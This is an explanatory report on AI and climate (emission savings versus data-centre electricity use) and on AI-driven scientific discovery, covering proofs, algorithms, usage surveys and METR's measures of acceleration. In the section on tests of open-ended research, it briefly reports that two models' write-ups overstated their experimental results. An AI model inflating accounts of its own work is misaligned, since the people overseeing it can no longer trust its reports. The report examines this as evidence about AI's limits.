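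The IEA assumed energy savings of 2–6% in heavy industries such as steel. Some high-technology factories could save more than 10%. In buildings that already have digital management systems, better control of heating and cooling could save around 10% of energy use, but the IEA expected few homes to have the necessary equipment.

The saving of 1,400 million tonnes is not a forecast, because the IEA sees "no momentum" towards such wide adoption. Poor data, missing equipment and a shortage of digital skills all hinder it. Axios' *Fears of AI speeding up climate change "overstated"* (2025) quotes the IEA as saying that even the full saving would be "far smaller than what is needed to address climate change".

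People may also use a service more when it becomes cheaper or more convenient, which economists call a rebound effect. Self-driving cars might use over 20% less fuel than ordinary ones, but people might switch to them from buses and trains. Oil could become cheaper too, partly because AI helps companies produce it. The IEA calculates that a price fall of $10 a barrel would add as much carbon dioxide as 20 million cars emit. It does not estimate an upper limit for rebound effects.

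The IEA has not published a new emissions estimate to replace the 1,400 million tonnes. In 2026 Spencer and Singh used the same analysis to estimate that AI could save 13.5 exajoules of energy in 2035, about 3% of the energy that consumers and businesses use worldwide. They also estimated that faster economic growth from AI could raise energy demand by 6 to 19 exajoules. They caution against subtracting one figure from the other because both are highly uncertain. Still, the potential saving falls within the range of the potential increase, so widespread adoption of AI might not reduce total energy use.

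In *Green and intelligent*, Stern, Romani and colleagues (2025) estimated how much AI could cut emissions from power, food and transport. According to LSE, the London university where some of them work, AI could avoid the equivalent of 3,200 to 5,400 million tonnes of carbon dioxide a year by 2035. This is two to four times the IEA's figure, but it also covers food and greenhouse gases other than carbon dioxide.

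The higher estimate also assumes that people apply AI effectively in these sectors. The World Economic Forum's *What is AI's role in the climate transition* (2025), which gives matching estimates, predicts a large net benefit only if people deliberately use AI to speed up low-carbon technologies. Market forces alone are unlikely to achieve this, according to the report. Its savings figures don't account for rebound effects or for the emissions from AI's own energy use, which it projects separately at 400 to 1,600 million tonnes a year by 2035.

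### Joshi's review of climate claims

In *The AI Climate Hoax*, the energy analyst Joshi (2026) collected the most prominent claims by companies and organisations that AI benefits the climate, and recorded what type of AI each one referred to and what evidence it gave. Only 26% of the claims cited published academic research, and 36% cited no evidence. Others relied on weaker sources such as company websites.

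A citation is only a rough guide to whether a claim is true. A company can measure a real saving without publishing a paper, and the estimate by Stern and colleagues is still a projection even though it appeared in a scientific journal. But outsiders can't check a claim that gives no evidence, and more than a third of the claims gave none.

Joshi's main argument is that most of the claimed benefits come from what Joshi calls traditional AI, which largely means task-specific models. Most of the growth in electricity use comes from generative AI, which produces text, images or video and includes ChatGPT and Gemini. Joshi found no case in which consumer generative systems had led to a substantial, verifiable cut in emissions. In Joshi's view, companies use the benefits of small models to justify the energy use of much larger ones.

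The contrail and methane systems support this distinction, because both use task-specific models and neither needs a chatbot. The spread of AI in general does not seem to bring large climate benefits. *The global diffusion of artificial intelligence exposes an efficiency–transformation gap* found only weak and unstable links between AI use and progress on climate action, though such correlations cannot show what AI caused.

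Joshi made the report with campaign groups that have a position on the issue, including Beyond Fossil Fuels, Stand.earth and Friends of the Earth US. Deciding which claims are "most prominent" also requires judgement, but Joshi has published the data, so others can check how the claims were sorted.

The best reply is that the two types of AI are less separate than Joshi suggests. Spencer and Singh agree that scientific models usually need far less computing, but point out that advances in one type often help the other. The transformer design behind chatbots has improved predictions of how materials behave, and AlphaFold uses it too. Researchers and grid operators are starting to use general-purpose models to work with their data. Coding agents, like the one that added a feature to Hoyer's atmospheric model, could also help climate researchers.

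This reply shows that generative AI can contribute to climate work, but the benefits may not require all of the growth in the technology's electricity use. Once researchers publish a useful design, others can build it into a small model without running more chatbots. So Joshi's distinction still matters when deciding which energy use the climate benefits can justify.

### How much electricity data centres use

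Data centres used about 485 terawatt-hours (TWh) of electricity in 2025, 17% more than in 2024, according to the IEA's *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly*. Use by AI-focused centres grew by 50%. The IEA's *Global electricity demand growth set to accelerate* (2026) reports world consumption of 28,600 TWh, so data centres accounted for about 1.7%. Data centres also run services such as email and online shopping, so AI uses only part of their electricity.

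The IEA estimates the 2025 figure mainly from the number of servers that manufacturers ship, with assumptions about how much power each one draws and how heavily it is used. Technology companies could make such estimates more reliable by publishing more data on their energy use.

Simple chatbot questions account for little of the growth in energy use. The energy needed for a given AI task has recently fallen at least tenfold a year. If a short AI answer replaced every ordinary internet search, the total would be under 4 TWh a year, less than 1% of what data centres use. But agents and video generation can use hundreds or thousands of times more energy per request than a short answer. A request that needs 1,000 times as much computing would still use 100 times as much energy after a tenfold gain in efficiency.

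The IEA expects data centres to use about 950 TWh in 2030, or 3% of the world's electricity. *Key questions on energy and AI* (Kauf, 2026) projects that electricity use will triple at AI-focused centres between 2025 and 2030 and grow by 40% at conventional ones. Shortages of chips, electrical equipment and grid connections have made the fastest growth less likely. The IEA's high-growth projection for 2030 fell from 1,264 TWh in the 2025 version to 1,008 TWh in the 2026 version.

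Longer-term projections vary much more. The IEA's scenarios for 2035 range from 942 to 1,637 TWh. In the baseline of *Scenario-based forecasting of the global energy demand and carbon footprint*, AI-related emissions in 2050 are 16.6 times their 2024 level. That result depends on assumptions about AI use, efficiency and power generation over a quarter of a century.

### Comparing savings with emissions

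Generating electricity for data centres emitted about 180 million tonnes of carbon dioxide in 2024, or 0.5% of the world total from burning fuel. This figure excludes backup generators and the emissions from making chips and constructing buildings. If emissions grew as fast as electricity use in 2025, they reached about 210 million tonnes that year. The IEA projects about 350 million tonnes in 2035.

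| Quantity | Million tonnes of CO₂ or equivalent | Type of figure |
|---|---|---|
| Saving in the American Airlines trial, 17 weeks | About 0.002 | Contrails observed, warming estimated |
| Methane leaks repaired after AI detection | No total | Some repairs confirmed |
| AI forecasting and control of power grids | No total | Individual cases |
| Data centre emissions, 2024 | 180 | Estimated from a model |
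| Data centre emissions, 2035 | About 350 | Projected |
| Savings from existing AI uses, 2035 (IEA) | 1,400 | Possible with wide adoption |
| Savings in power, food and transport, 2035 (Stern and colleagues) | 3,200–5,400 | Possible if AI is applied effectively |

At the 2024 rate, data centres emit as much in about six minutes as the whole contrail trial saved. The trial was small by design, so its total saving is a poor guide to what contrail avoidance could eventually achieve. By the same rough calculation, each of the 112 flights that followed its new route saved the equivalent of about nine tonnes. Matching the data centre emissions of 2024 would take about 20 million such flights a year. The trial selected flights likely to cause a lot of warming, so an average flight would save less.

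The savings measured so far are too small to offset the emissions from data centres, although nobody has added up all the savings from AI in use today. The IEA's *AI and climate change* puts the potential savings at four times the data centre emissions in its central projection for 2035. Industry, transport and buildings would need to achieve about a quarter of that potential to offset those emissions, and more if rebound effects are large.

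## How much people contributed in each case

In the contrail trial, AI only forecast where contrails would form. Researchers designed the trial, dispatchers decided whether to use the new routes, and pilots flew them. People contributed much less to OpenAI's October release in mathematics, where most results came from a single prompt to a single agent. The other cases fall between these two.

The amount of human guidance can vary even within one family of models. Claude worked largely by itself for Jarred Sumner in August, but Levent Alpöge guided its work on the Riemann proof.

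### Who did what

The table divides each case into four jobs. A question mark means that the entry is likely but unconfirmed.

| Case | Chose the problem | Had the central idea | Checked the result | Explained it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contrail avoidance | Researchers | Researchers, using AI forecasts | Researchers, with satellite images | Researchers |
| Protein shapes | Biologists | AlphaFold predicts the shape | Experimenters, for some proteins | Biologists |
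| Rentosertib | Insilico Medicine | AI proposed the target and molecules | Laboratories and trials, still under way | Researchers |
| Liver fibrosis drugs | Gary Peltz | AI co-scientist for three ideas, Peltz for two | Peltz's laboratory | Peltz's laboratory |
| A-Lab compounds | Researchers | Software chose most recipes | AI, then people, who corrected it | Researchers |
| Unit distance conjecture | OpenAI | An OpenAI model | Mathematicians | Nine mathematicians |
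| Share of zeta zeros, August | Sumner set a harder problem | Claude | Subagents, two mathematicians and Lean | The two mathematicians |
| Navier–Stokes with a force | OpenAI | Agents, building on published methods | Lean | OpenAI, in a 166-page report |
| October release | OpenAI | An OpenAI model | Lean for some, readers for the rest | The model, in its manuscripts |
| Riemann hypothesis | Alpöge | Alpöge and Claude | Volunteers and Lean | Nobody in full yet |
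| Minimum spanning trees | The three authors (?) | GPT-6.2 Astra | The authors | The authors |
| Cohen–Lenstra, one case | Google DeepMind (?) | Agents, with a mathematician's guidance | Computer, for the main theorems | Google DeepMind (?) |
| Invariant subspaces | Anthropic (?) | Claude | Anthropic staff and proof checkers | Claude, then Cătălin Badea |

People chose nearly all the problems. The August result on the zeta function is a partial exception, because Sumner asked for a proof of the Riemann hypothesis and Claude produced a different theorem. An AI supplied the central idea in most of the mathematical cases, but usually only part of it in other fields. Checking took far more human work in biology and materials than in mathematics, because people had to grow the cells, recruit the patients or reanalyse the X-ray data.

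A single entry such as "Claude" can also cover many kinds of work. *Learning more about Claude's mathematical capabilities* (Anthropic, 2026) breaks down what about 60 subagents did in August. Two developed the key ideas, 13 others contributed to them, 13 checked the arguments, and two helped to write the paper. The other 30, about half of the total, tried to find new ideas and failed. Employing people this way would be expensive, but the failures matter much less when the workers are copies of a program.

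Anthropic thinks Sumner's encouraging messages helped the model get past its initial doubt that it could make progress. It says a similar prompt helped Claude disprove the Jacobian conjecture, a decades-old claim about when certain functions can be reversed. Smithsonian Magazine's *A.I. Disproves a Decades-Old Mathematical Idea* reports that Alpöge used Claude Fable 5 for the disproof. Encouragement may therefore have been necessary for both results, but it requires no mathematical skill, and a simple program could send "keep going" just as well.

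### Three results from late 2026

Suppose a company wants to connect a group of towns by cable and knows the cost of each possible link. The cheapest set of links that connects every town is called a minimum spanning tree. With three towns and links that cost 3, 4 and 5, the company should build the first two, for a total of 7.

An algorithm for this has to look at every link, so its running time must grow at least in proportion to *m*, the number of links. An algorithm that makes random choices already achieved this rate on average. Bernard Chazelle's algorithm, which makes no random choices, came extremely close, with a running time proportional to *m* × α, where α grows so slowly that it stays below 5 for any network anyone could build. In 2002, *Linear-Time Pointer-Machine Algorithms for Path-Evaluation Problems on Trees and Graphs* still listed removing α as an open problem.

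On 23 November 2026, Sanjeev Khanna, Aaron Putterman and Junkai Song posted an algorithm that removes α. According to a blog post by Scott Aaronson that month, they wrote that the main ideas were "entirely generated by AI", in this case GPT-6.2 Astra, "with minimal human intellectual intervention". The three verified, simplified and clarified the argument. The result is therefore AI-discovered. The algorithm will save little time on real networks because α was already so small.

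Seth Pettie and Vijaya Ramachandran had earlier found an algorithm that is as fast as possible, to within a constant factor, among those that compare edge weights and make no random choices. Nobody could work out how fast that was. If the new algorithm also works only by comparing edge weights, theirs must run in linear time. Other researchers have started to cite the new result, including in *Linear Single-Source Shortest Path, Almost* (2026), which has a section acknowledging help from AI models.

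The second result is about factorisation. Among whole numbers, 6 breaks down into primes only as 2 × 3. Among numbers of the form *a* + *b*√−5, where *a* and *b* are whole numbers, 6 also equals (1 + √−5) × (1 − √−5), and none of these four factors breaks down further. The class group measures how badly unique factorisation fails in a number system. In the 1980s Henri Cohen and Hendrik Lenstra predicted how often each type of class group should occur. They predicted, for example, that the size of the group is a multiple of three in about 44% of the systems built from the square root of a negative number.

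Google DeepMind posted a proof of one case of the Cohen–Lenstra conjecture on 2 December. Radar Digital (2026) reports that a team of agents produced the proof using an internal version of Gemini 4, with guidance from the mathematician Carlo Pagano, and that a computer checked the main theorems. Whether to call the result AI-discovered or AI co-developed depends on what guidance Pagano gave. Suggesting a promising approach can contribute an essential mathematical idea, but asking the agents to recheck a lemma does not.

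Anthropic released the third result on the same day, in a paper signed by Claude. It concerns operators, which are rules that move the points of a space while respecting addition and scaling. When a globe spins, the points on its axis stay where they are, and the points in the plane of the equator move around but remain in that plane. The axis and the plane are both invariant subspaces. The invariant subspace problem asks whether every bounded operator on an infinite-dimensional Hilbert space, a type of space with lengths and angles that physicists use a great deal, has a closed invariant subspace other than the zero point and the whole space. (A bounded operator cannot stretch lengths by more than some fixed factor, and a closed subspace contains all its limit points.)

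In the 1980s, Per Enflo and C. J. Read built operators with no nontrivial closed invariant subspace, but in more general spaces that need not have angles. Claude built one in Hilbert space, so the answer to the invariant subspace problem there is no. The paper is five pages long, according to *5 страниц против столетия исследований* (Antipov, 2026). Only Claude signed it, but Anthropic's researchers confirmed the argument and improved the presentation.

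The Lean version has 3,753 lines, compared with about 17 million in the first version of the Riemann proof. Go Check Yourself's *GCY's audit of the claimed counterexample to the invariant subspace problem* (2026) reports that it passed three independent proof checkers and that the formal statement does concern Hilbert space. The theorem contradicts two papers from 2023, one of them by Enflo, which argued that every such operator has an invariant subspace. Within days, the mathematician Cătălin Badea published a full explanation of Claude's construction. An AI's proof can therefore be short and readable, and the time people need to understand it depends much more on the proof than on who found it.

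### How academics use ChatGPT

Most scientists use AI for more ordinary work. Liao, Shan and Chatterji (2026), in *Science at the Frontier*, analysed more than 580,000 research messages from 1,819 academics in a pilot programme that gave free access to ChatGPT. To protect privacy, the team did not read the messages. An automatic tool sorted them by activity, such as reading papers or writing code. The team also surveyed 251 participants.

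All three authors have ties to OpenAI. Carl Shan works there, Aaron Chatterji works there and at Duke University, and Chris Liao of the University of California, Berkeley, is a paid contractor for the company.

Reading and learning made up 28% of the average scientist's messages to ChatGPT, and writing and communication another 27%, according to 智东西's *科学家拿AI干什么？* (2026). About 68% of the scientists used ChatGPT to explore or develop research ideas, which the study defined as sending at least three messages about them. In about 71% of the messages about ideas, the scientist supplied a question or an idea and asked for help with it, and in about 23%, the scientist asked ChatGPT to propose research questions.

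The scientists also checked the output. About a third of requests led to a follow-up asking ChatGPT to clarify, check or revise its answer, and follow-ups were more common for tasks that needed more expertise. That share probably understates how much the scientists checked, because looking up a reference or repeating a calculation elsewhere leaves no message. In the survey, the most commonly named difficulty was the time spent checking and correcting, which 45% reported.

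On average, respondents estimated that the same work would take 1.9 times as long without AI. The figure was 2.83 for research software and 1.35 for managing research. For an important discovery that would take ten years without AI, about 22% of respondents expected it to take under three years with AI, and half expected four to seven years. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Survey Finds 97.6% of Respondents Expect AI to Speed Discovery* (2026) points out that these are estimates and expectations, not observed acceleration.

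*58万条ChatGPT消息揭示科学家如何使用AI* (许, 2026) collects other doubts raised by outside researchers. Alex Glynn of the University of Louisville argues that people are bad at judging their own productivity, and that AI enthusiasts are worse. The participants had applied for free access, so they were probably keener on AI than most academics. The team had not read the messages, so nobody could check the automatic sorting by hand. Elisabeth Bik, a consultant on research integrity, worries that scientists who ask AI for ideas will all pursue the same fashionable topics. Bik is also concerned that more than a quarter of the scientists used ChatGPT to assess manuscripts, because many journals restrict or ban the use of AI in peer review.

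The message counts do not measure the value of the ideas. If a scientist sends 200 messages about formatting and one that leads to a new experiment, formatting makes up almost the entire count. Liao says an important open question is how many AI-generated ideas end up in published papers.

Anthropic's study of about 207,000 research sessions with its model Claude suggests why everyday use looks so different from the famous proofs. Business Science Daily's *AI for Scientific Discovery* (2026) reports that scientists use the model most where it already performs well, not on the problems they call hardest. Usage figures are therefore weak evidence of what the model could do on harder problems.

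*AI in Science: Early Insights*, a Google study by Codreanu, Imas and colleagues (2026), found that scientists mainly use general-purpose models for coding, general analysis and manuscripts, and task-specific models for predictions and simulations, with little overlap between the two. Surveyed scientists used task-specific models about as much as coding assistants, so a study of chatbot messages misses a large part of the help that scientists get from AI.

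### Tests on open-ended research

OpenAI believes it has already built an automated "research intern". In *Research acceleration*, OpenAI (2026) defines this as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Its staff still set priorities and judge which ideas and results to pursue. OpenAI aims to have a more ambitious system, an automated AI researcher, by March 2028.

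Two tests in 2026 gave agents more of the researcher's job. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026), Kirgis and colleagues gave agents two research questions that other researchers had answered but not yet published. The agents did all the engineering, but the researchers who had answered the questions rejected both of the agents' results.

In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (October 2026), Epoch AI asked models to invent a method of training AI. People had recently found a good one that two of the models, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5, had not seen. After thousands of dollars' worth of experiments, GPT-5.6 Sol's method achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5's achieved 2%. For example, if the human method had cut an error score from 100 to 80, the models' methods would have cut it to 97 and 99.6. Both models' write-ups overstated their results. Two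 newer models did better, though neither fully solved the task. They already knew of the human method, so their scores are weak evidence that they could have invented it.

The agents in these tests could write code and run experiments, but they didn't come up with an idea as good as the human one, and they couldn't reliably judge their own results. Poor judgment also makes it harder to get better ideas from them, because an agent that mistakes a small gain for a large one has no reason to keep looking. A mathematical agent can use Lean to check its work reliably, but no similar tool exists for deciding whether a training method is interesting or whether an experiment answers the right question.

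Two questions and one invention task are a small sample, and stronger models have come out since. Gusev and Bernal Neira (2026), in *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers*, caution that a failure is evidence about one model on one date. Their own experiment went much better. They gave groups of agents a topic or a whole field, along with access to papers and computing tools, and told them to make useful progress without stopping, but supplied no scientific ideas. A fresh agent reviewed every result, and the agents verified what they could by proof or computation.

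Within weeks, the agents produced research notes, paper-length drafts and formal proofs in five areas of optimisation and physical science, and proposed laboratory experiments in a sixth. Gusev and Bernal Neira checked only part of this work and found no major scientific error in that part, but some of the results may not be new. The work was mostly theoretical and incremental, so it is compatible with the two failures. Agents may be able to extend a well-developed theory before they can come up with a method that changes how a field works.

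### How the limits differ

The time a researcher must still spend on a project limits how much a tool can speed it up. Suppose a hypothetical project takes 40 hours, with 10 spent choosing the question and judging the answer and 30 spent on the work in between. A tool that halves the 30 hours brings the total down to 25, so the researcher can finish 1.6 times as many projects. Even if the tool eliminated those 30 hours, the researcher could finish only four times as many.

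A system that works alone can take on ten times as many problems if its owner pays for ten times as much computing. Checking the results then becomes the bottleneck. If a person needs five hours to check each result, 100 results take 500 hours, or more than 12 weeks of full-time work. If Lean checks the argument and a person spends half an hour checking the definitions and the statement, the same 100 results take 50 hours. Automatic checking matters far more for a system that works alone than for a tool, whose user sees each result anyway.

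Gusev and Bernal Neira ran into this limit. They estimate that fully reviewing a few weeks of their agents' output would take them months. Scientists who use AI as a tool notice a milder version. In the Google survey, 46% of the scientists who saved time with AI spent over a quarter of the time saved checking its output. Respondents also reported a growing backlog of untested hypotheses, as one would expect if hypotheses become easier to generate but not to test.

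An AI tool helps most when its user has good questions and can recognise a wrong answer. With systems that work alone, money for computing matters more, and Gusev and Bernal Neira ask whether the best researcher will become the one with the largest computing budget. Alpöge's skill still mattered a lot in the Riemann proof, but the spanning tree authors say they added almost nothing to the main ideas.

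### Does any system work alone?

None of these systems works alone, so the AI doesn't deserve all the credit. People built and trained the models, chose most of the problems and decided which results were worth publishing. The models also relied on earlier human work, such as Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa's method for fluids and the papers behind Claude's August theorem.

This argument is convincing about credit but weaker about speed, because much of the human work happens only once. Training a model takes years of people's effort, but the same model can then attempt 4,000 problems. The papers it learned from can also be reused without extra work. The human work needed for each additional result limits the rate of new results, and for many of OpenAI's October results that work was little more than choosing a problem from a list and sending a prompt.

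Agents can also make some of the choices about what to study. Gusev and Bernal Neira specified only a topic or a field and let the agents decide what to work on within it. But somebody still has to decide whether the results matter. In mathematics, a published list of open problems partly settles this in advance, because researchers have already agreed that they want the answers. The failed tests on AI research had no such list.

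The objection is strongest in medicine, where people have to repeat much of their work for every result. An AI could propose 1,000 drug targets in an afternoon, but each drug that reached a late-stage trial would need its own doctors and patients. Rentosertib's trial alone needs 320 patients.

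## How much research as a whole has sped up

Famous results alone can't show that research has sped up, because people would have made some of these discoveries without AI. Measuring a speedup requires a record of how many results a field produced each year before and after AI became useful. Few fields keep such a record, and the best ones come from computing and mathematics.

### Before and after January 2026

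METR, a research group that tests what AI models can do, compiled these records in August 2026 for a note called *How much has discovery accelerated?* METR found that the discovery of software security flaws had accelerated sharply and mathematics had accelerated somewhat. Optimisation, which means making programs and algorithms more efficient, showed no clear change.

METR plotted discoveries over time and checked whether the slope changed around January 2026, when it thought the effects of AI might begin to show. For example, if people reported 10 flaws a year in a program for several years and then 30 a year, the slope would triple, no matter who found them. This method avoids having to decide how much credit an AI deserves, but it can't show what caused a change. AI agents collected and analysed the data, and METR warns that mistakes probably remain.

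The last column of this table assumes that reports continue at the same pace for the rest of 2026.

| Software | Flaws reported in 2025 | Flaws reported in 2026 | Yearly rate compared with 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| cURL (transfers files) | 9 | 36 by 24 June | 8 times |
| OpenSSL (encrypts internet traffic) | 6 | 39 by 5 August | 11 times |
| Firefox | 210 | 342 by 4 August | 2.8 times |
| Microsoft products | 1,243 | 1,927 by 11 August | 2.5 times |

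AI found at least 18 of the 39 flaws in OpenSSL, but only 1.3% of Microsoft's reports mention AI. Part of the rise in flaws found may come from people searching harder, with or without AI, and from higher spending. Anthropic alone has promised up to $100 million worth of computing for finding and fixing flaws.

The number of security flaws reported has grown faster than the number used in attacks. The security company VulnCheck counted 45% more reported flaws in the first half of 2026 than in the previous six months, but only 10% more that attackers had used. Attacks can come months or years after a flaw becomes public, so that gap may still close.

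Mathematicians posted 743 combinatorics papers to the main preprint archive in July 2026, about twice the monthly average for 2025, though METR doesn't treat a paper as a discovery. Old lists of open problems are a better test of progress, but most are short. The mathematician Ben Green keeps a list of 100 problems, and people solved just under two of them a year from 2019 to 2025. By August 2026, AI had helped to settle one more problem and half of another, and three mathematicians had solved a third problem. METR considers such evidence weak.

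The Erdős list is longer, but nobody knows exactly when people solved many of its problems. Some of the 111 problems that moved to "solved" between January 2024 and August 2025 had been solved years earlier (Quanta Magazine, 2026). METR dated each solution by the paper that Bloom's site cites, although Bloom warns against doing this. The resulting series speeds up in 2026, but also in 2024, and METR has no good explanation for the earlier speedup.

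METR followed seven data series on optimisation, including results from two contests to train a small AI model as fast as possible, the strength of the chess program Stockfish on fixed hardware, and the speed of Gurobi, software that solves planning problems. Stockfish has gained about 50 rating points a year since 2013, with no sign of a change in that rate. AI set a record in one of the training contests, cutting the previous time of 2.59 seconds by about 23%, but people had made gains of that size before.

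METR found this puzzling, because in January 2026 a team had used AI to beat the best known results on all five optimisation problems it tried. Secrecy may explain it, since METR can count only public discoveries and AI companies have good reason to keep quiet about ways to make their own models cheaper.

### The 100 most-discussed open problems

METR's data stop in mid-August, before most of the year's famous proofs. By then, mathematicians had solved only one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems. By late November, AI had helped settle two more.

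In December the blogger djbinder ranked open problems by how often papers mention them (*Quantifying the mathocalypse*, 2026). Of the top 100, 32 had been resolved in the previous six months, more than in the whole period from 1992 to 2025. The earlier record for a single year was four.

If people resolved at most 31 of these problems in those 34 years, they averaged less than one a year. Thirty-two in six months is a rate of 64 a year, about 70 times that average. Even if half of the 32 were counted wrongly, the remaining 16 would still be four times the previous record for a full year. This is the strongest evidence in any field that AI has raised the rate of important results.

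In the same count, counterexamples made up a fifth of the AI results among the top 300 problems, compared with a quarter of human results over the past decade. This weakens the idea that AI is mainly good at finding counterexamples.

However, mentions are an imperfect measure of importance. They capture how much other research refers to a problem, but they favour old problems with memorable names. One proof that settles several related problems can also inflate a count, and somebody has to decide whether to treat a partial answer as a resolution.

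ProofAtlas' *Top 500 Open Math Problems* (2026) instead ranks problems by having AI models compare them in pairs and judge which is more important, considering factors such as fame, reach across fields and practical impact. Leech and colleagues report that OpenAI's October release contained apparent proofs for 90 of these 500 problems, or 18%. The AI judges may share biases, but this result also suggests that AI is solving problems mathematicians care about.

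At 64 a year, AI would run out of problems on the list of 100 in about 13 months, even if the other 68 were all still open. Tao compares good open problems to drinking water in a country surrounded by sea. Anyone can invent more problems, such as calculating a very distant digit of pi, but very few teach mathematicians anything. If people don't find good new problems fast enough, the number solved each year will fall, however capable the models become.

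In a post that METR quotes, the mathematician Bartosz Naskręcki predicted in August that about 99% of current questions in mathematics would be solved by the end of 2026. By this count, about a third of the most-discussed problems had been solved with less than a month to go.

### Faster algorithms in theory and in practice

The autumn results included new algorithms as well as proofs, so METR's finding on optimisation needs another look.

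One of them solves 3SUM, the problem of deciding whether any three numbers in a list add up to zero. In the list −5, 1, 4, 9, the first three do. The textbook method takes about *n*² steps for *n* numbers, and decades of work had barely improved on it. *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP* (Alman and Vassilevska Williams, 2026) gives a method that takes only about *n* to the power 1.9992 steps. It also lowers the exponent from 3 to 2.9995 for finding the shortest route between every pair of points in a network. Claude discovered the central algorithm, the two computer scientists then simplified and strengthened it, and Claude verified the main results in Lean.

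The algorithm multiplies two matrices (tables of numbers) but calculates only the entries of the answer that someone needs. Ordinary fast methods calculate every entry. The new algorithm starts from a method published in 1982 and removes the steps that contribute only to unwanted entries. Alman and Vassilevska Williams had previously tried similar approaches with other formulas, without success.

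The saving is tiny for lists of realistic size. For a million numbers, *n* to the power 1.9992 is only about 1.1% smaller than *n*². The list would need about 10³⁷⁶ numbers for the new method to halve the number of steps. Both figures ignore any extra overhead in the new method.

The result matters much more in theory. Researchers had linked 3SUM and shortest paths to many other problems by showing that a faster algorithm for one would give a faster algorithm for another. They took these links as evidence that all of these problems were hard. Because of the same links, the improvement now also gives faster algorithms for problems such as tree edit distance, which biologists use to compare RNA structures.

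Matrix multiplication is one of METR's seven series. The ordinary way to multiply two *n*-by-*n* matrices takes about *n*³ operations. Mathematicians have lowered the exponent since 1969, but six improvements between 2010 and 2024 reduced it by only 0.0024 in total. By early October 2026, OpenAI had lowered it from about 2.371 to 2.25, a drop about 50 times as large. In November it released a proof that no algorithm can have a lower exponent, so the series will end there if the proof is correct. Maier (2026), in *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2*, reports that OpenAI has a Lean version of the proof, but that nobody had announced an independent check of that version by 30 November.

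The algorithm won't speed up real programs either. *Matrix Multiplication from Polynomial Packings* (Pass, 2026) gives an explicit version but calls it "galactic", because its running time includes a constant factor so large that it would outweigh the saving on any matrix a computer could store.

OpenAI's October release also beat the long-standing *n* log *n* methods for multiplying large whole numbers and for the Fourier transform, which splits a signal into its frequencies. Aaronson writes the new running time for the Fourier transform as *n* times log *n* to the power 0.9999999999999. Taken literally, that saves less than one step in a trillion on a billion data points. According to a later article by Maier, OpenAI lowered the power to one half in November. That saving is far larger, but both apply to a theoretical count of operations.

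Other results on Fortnow's list of the October computer science papers prove limits, so they can't speed anything up. For example, the proof of the Unique Games Conjecture implies that, under standard assumptions, no fast algorithm can get close to the best answer for certain problems. These limits are still important to know, and they can save people from looking for algorithms that don't exist.

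METR's finding is out of date for matrix multiplication but still holds for working software, at least up to August. Its other six series measure what programs achieve on real computers, and an algorithm that is faster only for impossibly large matrices won't change them.

### Papers, citations and topics

Other sciences have no list of agreed problems to count, so researchers mostly count papers. Hao and colleagues (2026) used papers from 1980 to 2025 to compare natural scientists who adopted AI with those who did not. *Bridging Distant Ideas* (Bazzichi, Riccaboni and Castellacci, 2026) reports that the adopters published 3.02 times as many papers, while the range of topics scientists studied narrowed by 4.63%.

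The first figure compares scientists who use AI with those who don't, so it doesn't show that AI triples a scientist's output. Suppose that AI users publish six papers a year and other scientists publish two. If the users already published five a year before adopting AI, it raised their output by only 20%. Scientists with more funding, larger teams or more ambition may adopt AI sooner and would publish more in any case.

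A closer comparison can give a much smaller figure, such as the 2.5% gain in papers among AlphaFold users. AlphaFold is one tool, and Hao and colleagues studied AI in general, so both results could be right. A trial that gave AI tools to randomly chosen laboratories a year before the others would be better evidence than either. The study that claimed to have such data was the one on materials research that MIT disowned.

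AI could narrow the range of topics scientists study in at least two ways. It works best where data are plentiful, which may draw scientists towards subjects that others have already studied thoroughly. Scientists with the same tools may also have the same ideas and duplicate one another's work. But the effect depends on the tool, since AlphaFold drew biologists towards neglected proteins. A narrowing of 4.63% is small, although it would matter more if the neglected topics were the ones most likely to produce surprises.

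In *Does Artificial Intelligence Advance Science?*, Ding, Lawson and Shapira (2026) tried to measure the quality of papers. They analysed more than a million publications from 2004 to 2024 and called a paper creative if it was novel and widely cited. They measured novelty by unusual combinations of earlier work and by new phrases. Papers that used AI were 5.5 to 10.2 percentage points more likely to be in the most creative tenth. If other papers have about a 10% chance of being in that group, papers that used AI have roughly a 16–20% chance.

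This is also a correlation, and the measures may be biased in favour of AI. A biologist who uses a neural network will probably cite computer science alongside biology, which can look like an unusual combination even if the biology is routine. AI has also been a fashionable subject, which attracts citations. Ding and colleagues also found that applying existing AI tools is associated mainly with new combinations of ideas, while adapting AI to a specific problem is associated more with new concepts, so if AI does make research more creative, the way scientists use it probably matters.

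Both studies mostly cover years before agents could do much research, so they can't show what 2026 models have done. Neither study shows that science as a whole now produces important results faster.

### The bottleneck formula

A simple formula shows how much the slow steps limit a project. If a share *p* of the work becomes *s* times faster and the rest stays the same, the whole project becomes faster by a factor of:

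1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*)

Computer engineers know this as Amdahl's law. As fractions of the original time, 1 − *p* is what the unchanged work still takes and *p*/*s* is what the faster work now takes. With *p* = 0.5 and *s* = 10, the project takes 0.5 + 0.05 = 0.55 of the original time, so it is about 1.8 times as fast. Even if AI did its half instantly, the project would be only twice as fast.

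| Share of the work that AI speeds up | 2 times faster | 10 times faster | 100 times faster | Instant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.3 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 90% | 1.8 | 5.3 | 9.2 | 10 |
| 99% | 2.0 | 9.2 | 50 | 100 |

In *Scattered thoughts on how doing math feels these days*, the blogger dynomight (2026) estimates that AI makes them about 50% more productive at mathematics, even though it now does in minutes some tasks that used to take them hours. We can put this estimate into the formula. It is a little below the average guess of the scientists in OpenAI's survey. dynomight explains that mathematics also involves thinking of theorems, writing and reorganising, and AI is still bad at some of this. Similarly, a plane that flew ten times as fast would not make the whole trip from London to Rome ten times faster, because you would still have to get to the airport and wait to board.

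Suppose AI does the tasks it is good at 30 times as fast, in six minutes instead of three hours. An overall speedup of 1.5 times then means that these tasks used to take up about a third of dynomight's time. Making AI infinitely fast at them would raise the overall speedup only to 1.53 times. If AI instead became equally good at twice as much of the work, the overall speedup would be 3 times. Someone in this position would therefore benefit far more from a model that can do more kinds of task than from a faster one.

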